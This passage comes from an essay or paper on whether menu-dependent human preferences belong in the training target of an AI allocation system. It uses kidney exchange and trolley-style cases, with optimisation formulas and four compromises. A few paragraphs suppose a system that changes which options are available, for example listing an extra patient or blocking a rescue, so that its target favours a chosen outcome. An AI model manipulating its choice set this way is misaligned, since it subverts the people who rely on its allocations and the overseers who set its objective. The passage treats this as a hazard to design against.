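People may defend whatever they have done, so this test needs a comparison. Researchers could include reversals caused only by the order of the options, without telling participants the cause. If people endorsed these as often as the others, their endorsement would be little reason to keep a context effect in the training target. Training in ethics does not seem to be a substitute for this comparison, since adding options to trolley problems influenced expert philosophers no less than lay people.

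Even if the test worked, people's endorsement of a preference would not be enough to show that it belongs in the training target. People might knowingly endorse a preference that is unfair to the patients who lose by it. A respondent can also have one considered view when matching and another when choosing, as many people apparently did with projects for women and men. The developers, or whoever oversees them, would still have to decide which view the system should follow.

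### How interactions change a kidney exchange

Including a context effect also makes the target harder to maximise. A kidney exchange looks for *cycles*, in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient and every patient receives one. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the exchange carries out cycle $c$ and 0 if it does not. In the version that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* describes, the algorithm solves

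$$\max \sum_c w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every patient } v, \qquad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \ge Q.$$

Here $w_c$ is the sum of the weights of the patients in the cycle, $|c|$ is their number, and $Q$ is the largest number of transplants possible. The constraints ensure that no patient or donor takes part in two cycles and that the weights never reduce the number of transplants. For example, suppose patient 2 could swap donors with either patient 1 or patient 3. Patient 2's donor can give only one kidney, so only one swap can take place. Either swap would help two people, so the algorithm matches patient 2 with whichever of patients 1 and 3 has the higher weight.

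Now suppose that the target includes an interaction between two patients. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be 1 for a patient who receives a kidney and 0 otherwise. The value of treating them is

$$V = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + w_{12}\, y_1 y_2.$$

If $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 0.4$ and $w_{12} = -0.3$, treating only the first patient is worth 0.5, treating only the second is worth 0.4, and treating both is worth 0.6. A sum of fixed weights that matched the two single-patient values would give 0.9 for treating both. The product $y_1 y_2$ makes the objective quadratic.

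If the two patients belong to the same cycle, the algorithm can simply include $w_{12}$ in the cycle's weight. The difficulty arises when they belong to different cycles $c$ and $d$, because the objective then contains $w_{12}\, x_c x_d$. Programmers can make it linear again by replacing the product with a new variable $z$ that must satisfy

$$z \le x_c, \qquad z \le x_d, \qquad z \ge x_c + x_d - 1, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

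These conditions force $z$ to be 1 when both cycles go ahead and 0 otherwise. But 200 patients form 19,900 pairs, and a pair may need several such variables if its patients could join many different cycles. Even without interactions, the problem is NP-hard when cycles have a maximum length, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Within-group interactions can therefore require a lot of computation, but the target still gives a single ranking of the sets of patients that the exchange could treat.

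### Targets that change with the menu

A menu-dependent utility ranks options only within each menu. This matters when a system can influence which options are available. In the three-patient example, A has a utility of 0.4 on the menu without C, and B has a utility of 0.5 on the menu with C. A system that could decide whether to list C might compare these numbers and add it. But subtracting 1 from all three utilities on the longer menu would make the shorter menu look better without changing any choice probabilities. People's choices within each menu contain no information about which menu they would prefer.

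Many systems have some influence over their menus. In the exchange simulated in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, unmatched pairs stay in the pool and may be matched later, so each transplant affects who is available afterward. A system that prepares a list for a committee has more direct influence, since it could get B approved over A by including C.

ARC has a similar problem. A system about to save the thousand people from paraplegia could block the dying person's rescue. On the remaining menu, the billion fingers would count, and the system should spare them. Developers could prevent this by having the system choose among whole plans at the start. A plan to block the rescue and then spare the fingers would compete with a plan to save the dying person, so the fingers would not count. This works only if the developers can specify when the first menu begins and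 the system does not reconsider its plan later.

### Four compromises

Developers could keep a menu effect they consider justified, which is safest when a system chooses once from a list it cannot influence. In other cases, they could write the reason into the description of the outcome, for example as a penalty for treating only minor harms while someone who could have been saved dies. One ranking would then cover every outcome, and others could inspect the rule. The system would also need a penalty for making someone impossible to save, because otherwise it could do that to avoid the first penalty.

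Averaging over menus restores a fixed score for each option. In the three-patient example, A leads B by 0.4 when C is absent and trails by 0.6 when C is present. If C appears on a fraction $q$ of menus, A's average lead is

$$0.4(1-q) - 0.6q = 0.4 - q.$$

A therefore ranks higher if C appears on fewer than 40 per cent of menus. A researcher who happened to include C more often would change who gets the kidney. Averaging also spreads a framing effect over all menus instead of removing it. If the reversal is justified, the average score gives the wrong answer on one of the menus.

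Keeping only within-group terms in the target avoids both the problem of influence over menus and the arbitrary choice of $q$. The model can include menu effects during fitting, and the target can then use a set function with one value for each group. Such a target can treat the old woman and the man as a couple, but it cannot follow ARC, and its developers have to decide which menu the fixed values should match. Keeping only these terms seems a reasonable default for an allocation system, because what happens to a group's members when they are helped together is part of the outcome, and the system cannot change a group's value by adding or removing other options.

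A system could also defer to a person when targets with and without the context effect favour different groups, much as Gilbert and colleagues' method abstains when equally simple models disagree. The person would also see a menu and could show the same effect, so the system should present the choice both with and without the extra option. Reviewing every disputed case may take too long in an exchange that runs matches daily. A committee could instead review each kind of reversal in advance and publish its decision. A committee already sets the patient weights for the US kidney exchange, although *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* criticises that process as opaque.
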